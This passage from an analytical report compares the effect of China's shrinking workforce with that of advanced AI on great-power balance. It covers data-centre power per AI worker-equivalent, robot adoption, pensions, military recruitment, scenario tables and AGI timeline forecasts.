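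The formula, like RAND's model of two blocs, assumes that AI can do any job a person can. If AI can write a hospital's records but cannot lift its patients, however, extra AI does not make up for a missing nurse. M therefore counts only for work machines can do.

### Replacing one year's lost workers

China's working-age population, officially people aged 16 to 59, shrank by 6.6 million in 2025, to 851 million, according to BOFIT's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026). The number of people in work, 725 million, can change by a different amount because some people of working age have no job and some older people do. But 6.6 million is a reasonable figure for an example.

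The next step is to estimate how much power a worker-equivalent needs. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, gives a central estimate of about 12 million tokens for an AI to do a day's work. These tokens cost about $17. Roughly 60% of that price pays for running the model, and 12% of the running cost is electricity, or about $1.20. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, $1.20 buys 20 kilowatt-hours. Over 250 working days this comes to 5,000 kilowatt-hours, or an average of about 570 watts throughout the year.

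At 570 watts each, 6.6 million worker-equivalents need 3.8 gigawatts (GW). China had 32 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and should add another 28 GW by 2030, or 5.6 GW a year, according to Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. They expect all these data centres to use 289 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, a little over half of what they would use at full capacity. If the new AI workers' data centres ran at the same rate, China would need almost 7 GW of capacity to replace one year's loss, more than the 5.6 GW it should add in a year.

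Other estimates of the power per worker are very different. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that OpenAI's chips for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, could do the work of 7 million people on tasks AI can already do. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and everything else in a data centre. That gives 120 watts per worker. Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert work, which averages about 200 watts per worker over a year.

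| Assumption | Watts per worker-equivalent | Average power to replace 6.6 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, most optimistic (300 million workers) | 3 | 0.02 GW |
| Epoch AI, central (7 million workers) | 120 | 0.8 GW |
| Milkweed | 200 | 1.3 GW |
| EA Forum post, central | 570 | 3.8 GW |
| Epoch AI, most pessimistic (400,000 workers) | 2,100 | 14 GW |
| EA Forum post, before its correction | 24,000 | 160 GW |

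The last row uses the post's original assumption that a day's work would cost about $700 in tokens. The author cut this to about $10 to $17 after a reader pointed out that real office tasks cost much less. Nobody has good data on how many tokens a day of harder work takes, and the power needed rises in proportion to that number.

The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are giving AI harder tasks, some of which take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. If power per worker fell just tenfold overall, the central EA Forum figure would drop from 3.8 GW to less than 0.4 GW.

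Electricity is therefore unlikely to stop China from replacing office workters with AI. China will lose roughly 240 million working-age people between 2024 and 2050. Even if replacing each of them took 570 watts, the total would be about 1,200 TWh a year, or 12% of the 10,368 TWh that China used in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Chips are a tighter limit. By Epoch AI's central estimate, replacing the people lost in one year would take about 450,000 H100s or their equivalent, and export controls make it hard for China to buy them.

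AI in data centres also cannot replace the factory workers China is losing, because that requires robots. It adds to the supply of office labour, which China already has in surplus, and Zang warns that automation could remove the junior positions that used to take in new graduates.

### Ageing and robots

There is good evidence that ageing leads companies to automate factories. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared 60 countries between 1993 and 2014, measuring ageing by the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55. Ageing alone explained about 35% of the variation in how many robots countries added. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio went with 1.6 more robots per thousand industrial workers, while the average country added about three.

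Robots could affect a region's age structure instead of the other way round, because factories might attract young migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later automation could not have changed, and got a similar result. Their explanation is that people under 56 do most manual production work, so a shortage of them raises wages and makes robots worth buying. The effect was stronger in industries that rely on these workers, as this explanation predicts. Ageing countries also patented and exported more automation technology, which then spread to younger countries.

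The study found no such effect on computers or hand-operated machine tools. Its results therefore support the claim that ageing encourages automation of physical work, but provide little evidence about AI that does office work or research.

Current robot figures partly fit the pattern. Factories worldwide now use about 5 million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The next table combines that report's figures for 2025 with robot densities from the federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026).

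| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 193 |
| United States | 38,500 | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,066 |
| Germany | Just under 25,000 | 469 |

China installed 354,000 robots, 59% of the world's new ones, but still has fewer per employee than the United States because its manufacturing workforce is so large. It is catching up fast, with two and a half times as many per employee as in 2020. But to make up for 6.6 million people, each new robot would have to do the work of about 19 people, even if none replaced an older robot.

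China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robots at the centre of industrial policy and directs AI research towards physical uses, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) cites the federation's forecast that Chinese installations will grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, partly because of labour shortages. The federation represents the robot industry, so it has an interest in high forecasts. China also has motives other than ageing, since the plan stresses technological self-reliance and the car industry increased its robot purchases by 38% in 2025.

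### AI's gains and the cost of ageing

The production function used earlier implies that population change will lower China's output by 17% between 2026 and 2050, or a little under 0.8% a year. To cancel that loss, AI would have to raise output about 20% above what it would otherwise be. The gain Daron Acemoglu estimates, about 1% over ten years, would offset only a small part of the loss, while the lowest gain Aldasoro and colleagues estimate, 20%, would offset all of it.

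Measured gains are closer to Acemoglu's figure. *From Russia, With Tokens*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, cites a US Federal Reserve study which estimated that AI had raised total productivity by 1.1%, using data from late 2024, when about a quarter of workers used AI. An equal gain in China would make up for about a year and a half of ageing. AI systems have improved a great deal since late 2024, so the gain is probably larger now.

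If AI benefited China and the United States equally, it would not offset China's loss of about 19% relative to the United States. To offset that loss, China would have to use AI more widely or more effectively than the United States does. This is possible, since the IEA describes China as particularly focused on applying AI across its economy.

Russia has a more urgent labour shortage and fewer means to relieve it. Its labour force has fallen from 76.2 million in 2011 to about 72.5 million, and its labour minister reportedly told President Putin that the country would need at least 2.4 million more workers by 2030. A Russian state academy predicts that AI will do the work of more than 3.6 million people by then. That would more than cover the shortage, but most of the predicted labour saving comes from an assumed rise in productivity of 15% to 20%. AI alone would have to raise productivity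 by about 3% a year, while Russia's total productivity growth has averaged about 1%.

Georgetown Security Studies Review concludes that AI will play only a "relatively minor role" in easing Russia's decline in the near and medium term. Russia's shortage of chips supports this conclusion. Sber, the leading Russian AI company, reportedly obtained 9,000 AI chips in the first three years of the war in Ukraine. Even if each chip matched an H100, Epoch AI's central estimate implies that all 9,000 could do the work of about 130,000 people. Russia could use Chinese AI instead, but it worries about depending on China, which may not want to share its best technology with a country whose secrets American intelligence has repeatedly obtained.

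### Where people remain hard to replace

China could have plenty of AI to do office work and still be short of carers, because ageing increases the demand for care in particular, and care is hard to automate. Factory robots do well at repetitive tasks in places built for them, but a carer who helps a frail person out of bed has to adapt to a different body and room each time, and a mistake can cause serious injury. Construction is also difficult to automate, because building sites change every day. Human-shaped robots might eventually do both kinds of work, but they still have to prove their efficiency in real workplaces, according to Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*.

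People also buy things and pay taxes. An AI worker-equivalent does not buy an apartment or a car, so a country with fewer people needs other sources of demand, such as exports, investment or higher spending per person. The lost consumer demand limits the country's growth only if the AI's owners save their extra income and nobody else borrows or invests it.

Taxes are a more direct problem because many governments fund pensions from wages. Suppose pensions cost 10% of output. If wages are 65% of output, a tax of about 15% on wages covers them, but if automation reduces wages to 40% of output, the tax has to rise to 25%. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that labour's share of income fell in the industries most suited to automation. But if output also doubled and pension spending did not rise, a tax of 12.5% would be enough. A government could also tax profits, though that is difficult if the companies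 that own the AI are abroad.

### Recruits and autonomous weapons

A shortage of young people also makes armies more expensive. Russia pays its recruits very high salaries and bonuses to compete with private employers, which leaves less money for weapons and research. Autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person steering them, could reduce the number of soldiers an army needs.

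Suppose an army wants 10,000 drones in the air at all times, and pilots work in three shifts. With one pilot for each drone, it needs 30,000 pilots. If software flies the drones and one person supervises 20 of them, the army needs 1,500 supervisors. It still needs people to transport, arm and repair the drones, and to occupy any territory it captures.

Military AI may relieve a shortage of people sooner than civilian AI does, because some of it is easier to build. A drone that recognises targets needs less advanced chips than a large language model does, and Russia can buy those chips on the grey market. Russia has given military AI priority over civilian AI and can test it in a war, so it may stay competitive on the battlefield while its economy falls further behind.

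China is unlikely to run out of recruits soon, so autonomous weapons would matter there mainly because they reduce casualties. Nicholas Eberstadt doubts that a country of one-child families would accept heavy losses. This would be less of a constraint if machines did more of the fighting, because fewer parents would lose a child and might turn against the war. Mark Haas's argument that the rising cost of soldiers will restrain ageing powers would also be weaker, although drones and missiles would still compete with pensions for money.

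### Three cases

The importance of population depends on how much AI each country has. The next table counts everyone of working age in 2050 as a worker and adds invented numbers of AI worker-equivalents. If AI stays modest, it adds 10% to each workforce. If it spreads widely, China and the United States each have 2 billion AI worker-equivalents and India has 500 million. If the United States keeps a long lead, it has 5 billion, China has 500 million and India has 200 million.

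| Effective workers in 2050 (millions) | China | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 745 | About 230 | About 1,100 |
| AI stays modest | 820 | 253 | 1,210 |
| AI spreads widely | 2,745 | 2,230 | 1,600 |
| Long American lead | 1,245 | 5,230 | 1,300 |

At today's efficiency of 570 watts per worker-equivalent, China's 2 billion worker-equivalents would need 10,000 TWh of electricity a year, about as much as the whole country uses now. America's 5 billion would need more than three quarters of the electricity the world now uses. These cases therefore assume that AI becomes much more efficient, and also that robots can do physical work.

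If AI stays modest, ageing matters nearly as much as it would without AI. Losing 240 million people lowers China's effective workforce by 24%, with or without AI. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (2026) models a world economy in which population change has its full effect. When it replaces the UN's 2017 projections with its 2024 ones, China's share of world output in 2100 falls from 25.6% to 14.9%, while the American share rises from 11.2% to 14.4%. The United States does well in this case as long as it admits enough immigrants. India gains the most workers but must find productive jobs for them.

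If AI spreads widely, the same loss of people would lower China's effective workforce by only 8%. China also makes most of its own robots and has ample electricity, so it could be among the countries that benefit most. The United States would no longer need a large population to match China's output. Other ageing countries may find it harder to benefit. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, supplying 30 GW to AI would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

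India's position is less certain when AI is cheap everywhere. Indians could get medical advice, teaching and engineering help that they can't afford now. But AI would compete with India's office workers, and the country's low wages would attract fewer factories if robots abroad could do the work as cheaply. India installed only 10,500 industrial robots in 2025, although the number has grown by 27% a year since 2020. A young population would then be an advantage only if India could tax or own enough of the new wealth to support people without work.

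If the United States held a long lead in AI, it would have more than four times China's effective workforce. Ageing would shrink China's effective workforce by 16%, twice as much as if AI spread widely, because China would have less AI to replace the missing people. A lead in AI and a rival's ageing can therefore reinforce each other. India would have a slightly larger effective workforce than China, and its income might depend heavily on whether the United States sold it access to AI. If China held the same lead, it would have nearly eight times America's effective workforce, and its demographic decline would hardly matter.

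### Whether a large population becomes a burden

In *Will China supplant US hegemony* (2018), Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argues that AI could turn China's population from an advantage into a handicap. If robots rather than workers dominate production over the next 100 years, he suggests, having a large population to look after may hold China back, and ageing will make the problem worse. He also expects robots to weaken China's advantage in manufacturing and thinks that its centralised government might prevent it from leading in technology.

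Suppose that by 2050 machines do all the work, China and the United States each produce $20 trillion a year, and supporting each person costs $5,000 a year. China spends $6.3 trillion on its 1.26 billion people and has $13.7 trillion left for weapons, research and investment. The United States spends $1.9 trillion and has $18.1 trillion left, about a third more. So Rogoff's argument works if people no longer produce enough to pay for their own support.

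But if machines raised output to $200 trillion in each country, the United States would have only 2% more left than China after supporting its population. A large population would then be a serious burden only if people's expectations rose with output. If support rose to $50,000 a person, the United States would again have about a third more left. China's government might find it easier than an elected one to keep spending on each person low, although it would risk unrest.

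Rogoff's argument also makes China's population decline look less harmful. If people cost more than they produce, a country gains by having fewer of them, and India, whose population is still growing, has more reason to worry than China. The argument doesn't apply to ageing, because old people need more care than young ones and machines are still bad at providing it.

His prediction about manufacturing has done poorly so far. China now installs more robots than the rest of the world combined, and Chinese companies supply 55% of those it installs. A response to Rogoff published by Equitable Growth pointed out at the time that Shenzhen was already at least as important as any other place for innovation in small high-tech devices. His doubts about Chinese leadership in technology have held up better, since American companies still lead in AI models, though only by about half a year. His main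 claim, about a world in which robots do most of the work, remains untested.

### Demographic decline as a motive to race

An ageing country gains proportionally more from artificial workers as its workforce shrinks. AI that could do the work of 100 million people would have been equivalent to a 10% increase in China's working-age population in 2024, but would be equivalent to a 13% increase in 2050, when that population will be smaller. Ageing therefore gives China a stronger reason to want advanced AI.

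Population decline gives China much less reason to get advanced AI first than to get it at all. At the 2025 rate of decline, a six-month delay would leave China without the work of about 3.3 million people, or 0.4% of its working-age population, for as long as the delay lasts. That is a small loss compared with the dangers of a race. Decline becomes a reason to race only if China expects the leader to withhold the technology or use its lead to keep others behind.

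The prospect of AI could make an ageing state more patient. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that a power whose rise is ending may use force while it still can. If China's leaders expect robots to make up for missing workers and soldiers, they have less reason to think that waiting will weaken China. If they expect the United States to gain much more from AI than China does, they have more reason to think that waiting is dangerous, but this would be true even if China's population were growing.

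Acemoglu and Restrepo's study provides the closest evidence that ageing pushes countries towards new technology, but it concerns companies buying and inventing industrial machines because workers are scarce, and it ends before modern AI. Zang shows that China's government wants AI and automation to offset ageing, but does not test whether China would invest less if its population were young. Neither study shows that demographic decline makes a government race for superhuman AI, and no other study seems to show this.

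A simple comparison between countries gives the idea little support. The United States is ageing more slowly than most of its rivals and leads in AI. Japan and Italy are much older and have no leading AI company. Russia badly needs workers, yet its government will probably spend less than $500 million on non-military AI over five years, while the American government spent over $5 billion in 2025 alone. Money and access to chips explain these differences better than age does. A proper test would separate these influences, perhaps by predicting ageing from past birth rates, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did. But so few countries can afford to compete for the lead that the result would probably be inconclusive.

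## Comparing the size and timing of the two changes

Population change will almost certainly shift the balance between the great powers a little every year, but nobody knows whether a lead in AI would shift it enormously or hardly at all.

| | A lead in AI | Population change |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From almost nothing to 26 percentage points of growth a year | About 0.65 points of growth a year if the workforce shrinks by 1% a year |
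| Speed | Months to about ten years | Decades, with most of China's loss after 2035 |
| Certainty | Nobody has measured the probabilities | Fairly well known until 2050, except for migration |
| Reversibility | Followers may catch up early on, but perhaps not once the gap is wide | More births take about 20 years to help, while immigration and later retirement help within a few years |
| Who can act | A few companies, and mainly the American and Chinese governments | Every government, as well as employers and families |

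A government that ignores low birth rates for five years makes a slow problem slightly worse, but one that ignores a self-reinforcing gap in AI for that long may have no remedy left. Sytsma warns that governments may have less time to respond to such a gap than they usually take to make policy, so he recommends preparing responses in advance.

### Both on one scale

The two changes can be compared by their effect on annual economic growth. To open a hundredfold income gap in 20 years, the extreme case in Sytsma's simulations, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. A workforce that shrinks by 1% a year lowers growth by about 0.65 points, according to the production function used earlier for China. The AI effect is 40 times as large, so a 2.5% chance of a hundredfold gap has the same expected effect on growth as the shrinking workforce.

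The next table assumes that the two countries start with equal incomes and end up either still equal or a hundredfold apart.

| Chance of a hundredfold gap | Average growth difference | Income ratio if that difference lasted 20 years | Average of the possible income ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.26 points | 1.05 | 2 |
| 10% | 2.6 points | 1.7 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 13 points | 11.5 | 50.5 |

The last two columns differ because compounding gives the extreme case much more weight when we average incomes instead of growth rates. At 10%, the leader is on average 1.7 or 10.9 times as rich, depending on the method, but neither ratio can occur in the example. A government that prepared for either average would do too much in nine cases out of ten and far too little in the tenth.

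An expected value also leaves out whether anyone can change the outcome. Suppose a policy reduces the follower's annual growth by 0.1 points. If it lowers the chance of a hundredfold gap from 10% to 9%, it saves 0.26 points on average, which is more than the follower gives up. If the chance is 50% and the policy cannot lower it, the follower gives up that growth for nothing, even though the expected loss is five times as large as at 10%. A planner therefore needs to know what each measure would achieve and how soon it has to start.

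### When superhuman AI might arrive

Forecasts of the arrival date differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters define arrival differently. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest forecast from the AI Futures Project. Its first milestone is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Its second is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and so comes close to superhuman AI.

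Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about AGI. Panellists forecast when most of them would agree that a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful tasks and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

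Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has a weak and a strict definition of general AI. According to The Decoder, the weak one requires a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, and the strict one adds robotics, such as assembling a car from written instructions, and a conversation test in which the questioner tries to expose the machine.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
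|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100, and if so, a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Weakly general AI | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
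| Metaculus, October 2026 | General AI, including robotics | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because of a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. Their main extrapolations now put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

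This is better evidence of self-improvement than earlier surveys of how productive staff felt, but it concerns one company and is very uncertain. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, AI itself would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

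Their dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The AI Futures Project said in August that it forecasts what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. If companies or governments pause, superhuman AI will arrive later, even if the forecast was right about what was feasible.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the panel's forecasts by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. AGI would then become more likely than not in the late 2050s.

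The panel's dates may be too late. Its median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. METR announced a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does, but we can't tell from 18 months of forecasts who is right about the 2040s.

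Metaculus users' median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027, superintelligence would follow in January 2030, ten months before their median date for general AI under the strict definition. The dates conflict partly because different groups answer each question and partly because the strict definition requires robotics.

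These forecasts also change quickly. In June 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, almost ten months later than the October median. Zvi concludes that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence arrives later.

### Arrival in 2028, 2035 or 2050

The next table shows how much the great powers' populations will have changed by three possible arrival dates. The figures are based on the UN projections discussed earlier, with the projected change spread evenly over the years for every country except China.

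| Change since 2026 | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, working-age population | Up to 1% lower | 6% lower | 25% lower |
| United States, working-age population | Less than 1% higher | 1–2% higher | 4% higher |
| India, working-age population | 1% higher | 5% higher | 14% higher |
| Japan, total population | 1% lower | 5% lower | 13% lower |
| Russia, total population | Less than 1% lower | 2% lower | 5% lower |

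The figures for Japan and Russia probably understate the loss of workers, because a growing share of each population will be old. The table has no row for the European Union because some members' populations are shrinking while others' are growing. Montoya and colleagues give a larger increase for the United States, about 13%, but they count the labour force and start in 2020.

If superhuman AI arrives in 2028, each great power's workforce will be nearly the same size as it is today, so population change would have almost no influence on who develops it first. Most of the decline in China's workforce would come afterwards, when machines might be able to do much of the work the lost workers would have done.

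However, there may be a delay between AI becoming able to do people's jobs and actually doing them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing at least half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives, and a 25% chance that this will take less than three years.

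If AI arrived in 2028 and took ten years to spread, it would be in wide use by 2038, when China's workforce will already be shrinking fast. If it arrived in 2035, it would not be in wide use until 2045, after China had lost nearly a fifth of its workers. Ageing could therefore do a lot of damage even if AI eventually replaced everyone who retired. AI might spread faster in weapons software or AI research, because a few organisations could adopt it without waiting for the rest of the economy.

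If superhuman AI does not arrive until 2050, China will already have lost about a quarter of its workforce. Its output would be about 19% lower relative to America's than if both populations had stayed stable, leaving less money for chips and data centres. Population change could then affect who builds superhuman AI first, but that is very unlikely if the technology arrives in 2028.

### How people rank the two concerns

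Few people compare the two directly. Elon Musk did so at a conference in Shanghai in 2019, when he predicted that population collapse would be the world's biggest problem in 20 years, assuming AI turned out well. That condition excludes the AI outcomes that people fear most, so someone could agree with him and still consider AI the greater danger. Nicholas Eberstadt makes a more detailed argument that population decline may have ended China's chance of primacy, but he was not ranking population decline against superhuman AI.

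The best reason to give population change more weight than AI is that the decline is already happening and requires no technical breakthrough. Someone who puts the chance of a hundredfold AI gap below 2.5% can reasonably expect ageing to affect China's growth more on average, as long as smaller AI gaps don't add much. But that much confidence is hard to justify after AI progress surprised most forecasters.

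Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, took nearly the opposite view at a World Economic Forum meeting in 2024. He suggested that rich countries with shrinking populations could benefit because they would adopt robots and AI quickly and have less social conflict when machines replaced workers. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues, though not about population, also makes it look less important. If AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, China's heaviest losses of workers would still be years away. But China needs carers and factory workers more than office workers, so its ageing would stop mattering only if robots improved as well.

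Others think both changes matter because one affects how countries respond to the other. Montoya and colleagues suggest that China's investment in science education may be an attempt to offset its demographic decline. They also recommend that American intelligence analysts use population data as an early warning of changes in China's priorities. This view has the most support, since it holds whichever change is larger.

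For example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would pause AI capability gains between 2035 and 2040, when a shrinking workforce would reduce China's output by about 5% unless it could replace the missing workers. China might accept the pause if it could keep using existing AI and building robots, but resist a pause that also restricted their use. A negotiator who ignored population change could mistake that resistance for a plan to race for dominance.

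### Comparing like with like

Comparing a hundredfold AI gap with an ordinary year of ageing compares the worst case for AI with the average case for demography. In a milder AI case, AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth and one country lags the other by six months, which produces an income gap of about 8%. China's ageing would produce the same gap with the United States in about nine years.

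China between 2035 and 2050 is a severe demographic case, because its workforce will shrink by about 1.5% a year. If investment falls at the same rate, output could lose the full 1.5 points a year. That is far below 26 points, but more than twice the 0.65 in the first comparison. The AI effect is therefore much larger in the extreme cases, but ageing can matter as much or more in the milder ones.

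Population projections also become much less certain after about a generation, because most of the workers they count have not yet been born. In the world-economy model described earlier, China's projected share of output in 2100 fell by two fifths after seven years of new UN data. The American projection is uncertain even before 2050, because a change in immigration policy can alter the workforce within a few years.

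Finally, preparing for one change need not take resources away from preparing for the other. If the United States admits more skilled immigrants, it gains both taxpayers and AI researchers. Later retirement adds workers without using AI chips, and inspecting data centres costs very little compared with a national pension system. Some measures need the same money, especially in China, where the government may not be able to afford them all. But a government can judge those measures by their costs and results without first deciding whether AI or ageing is the greater danger.
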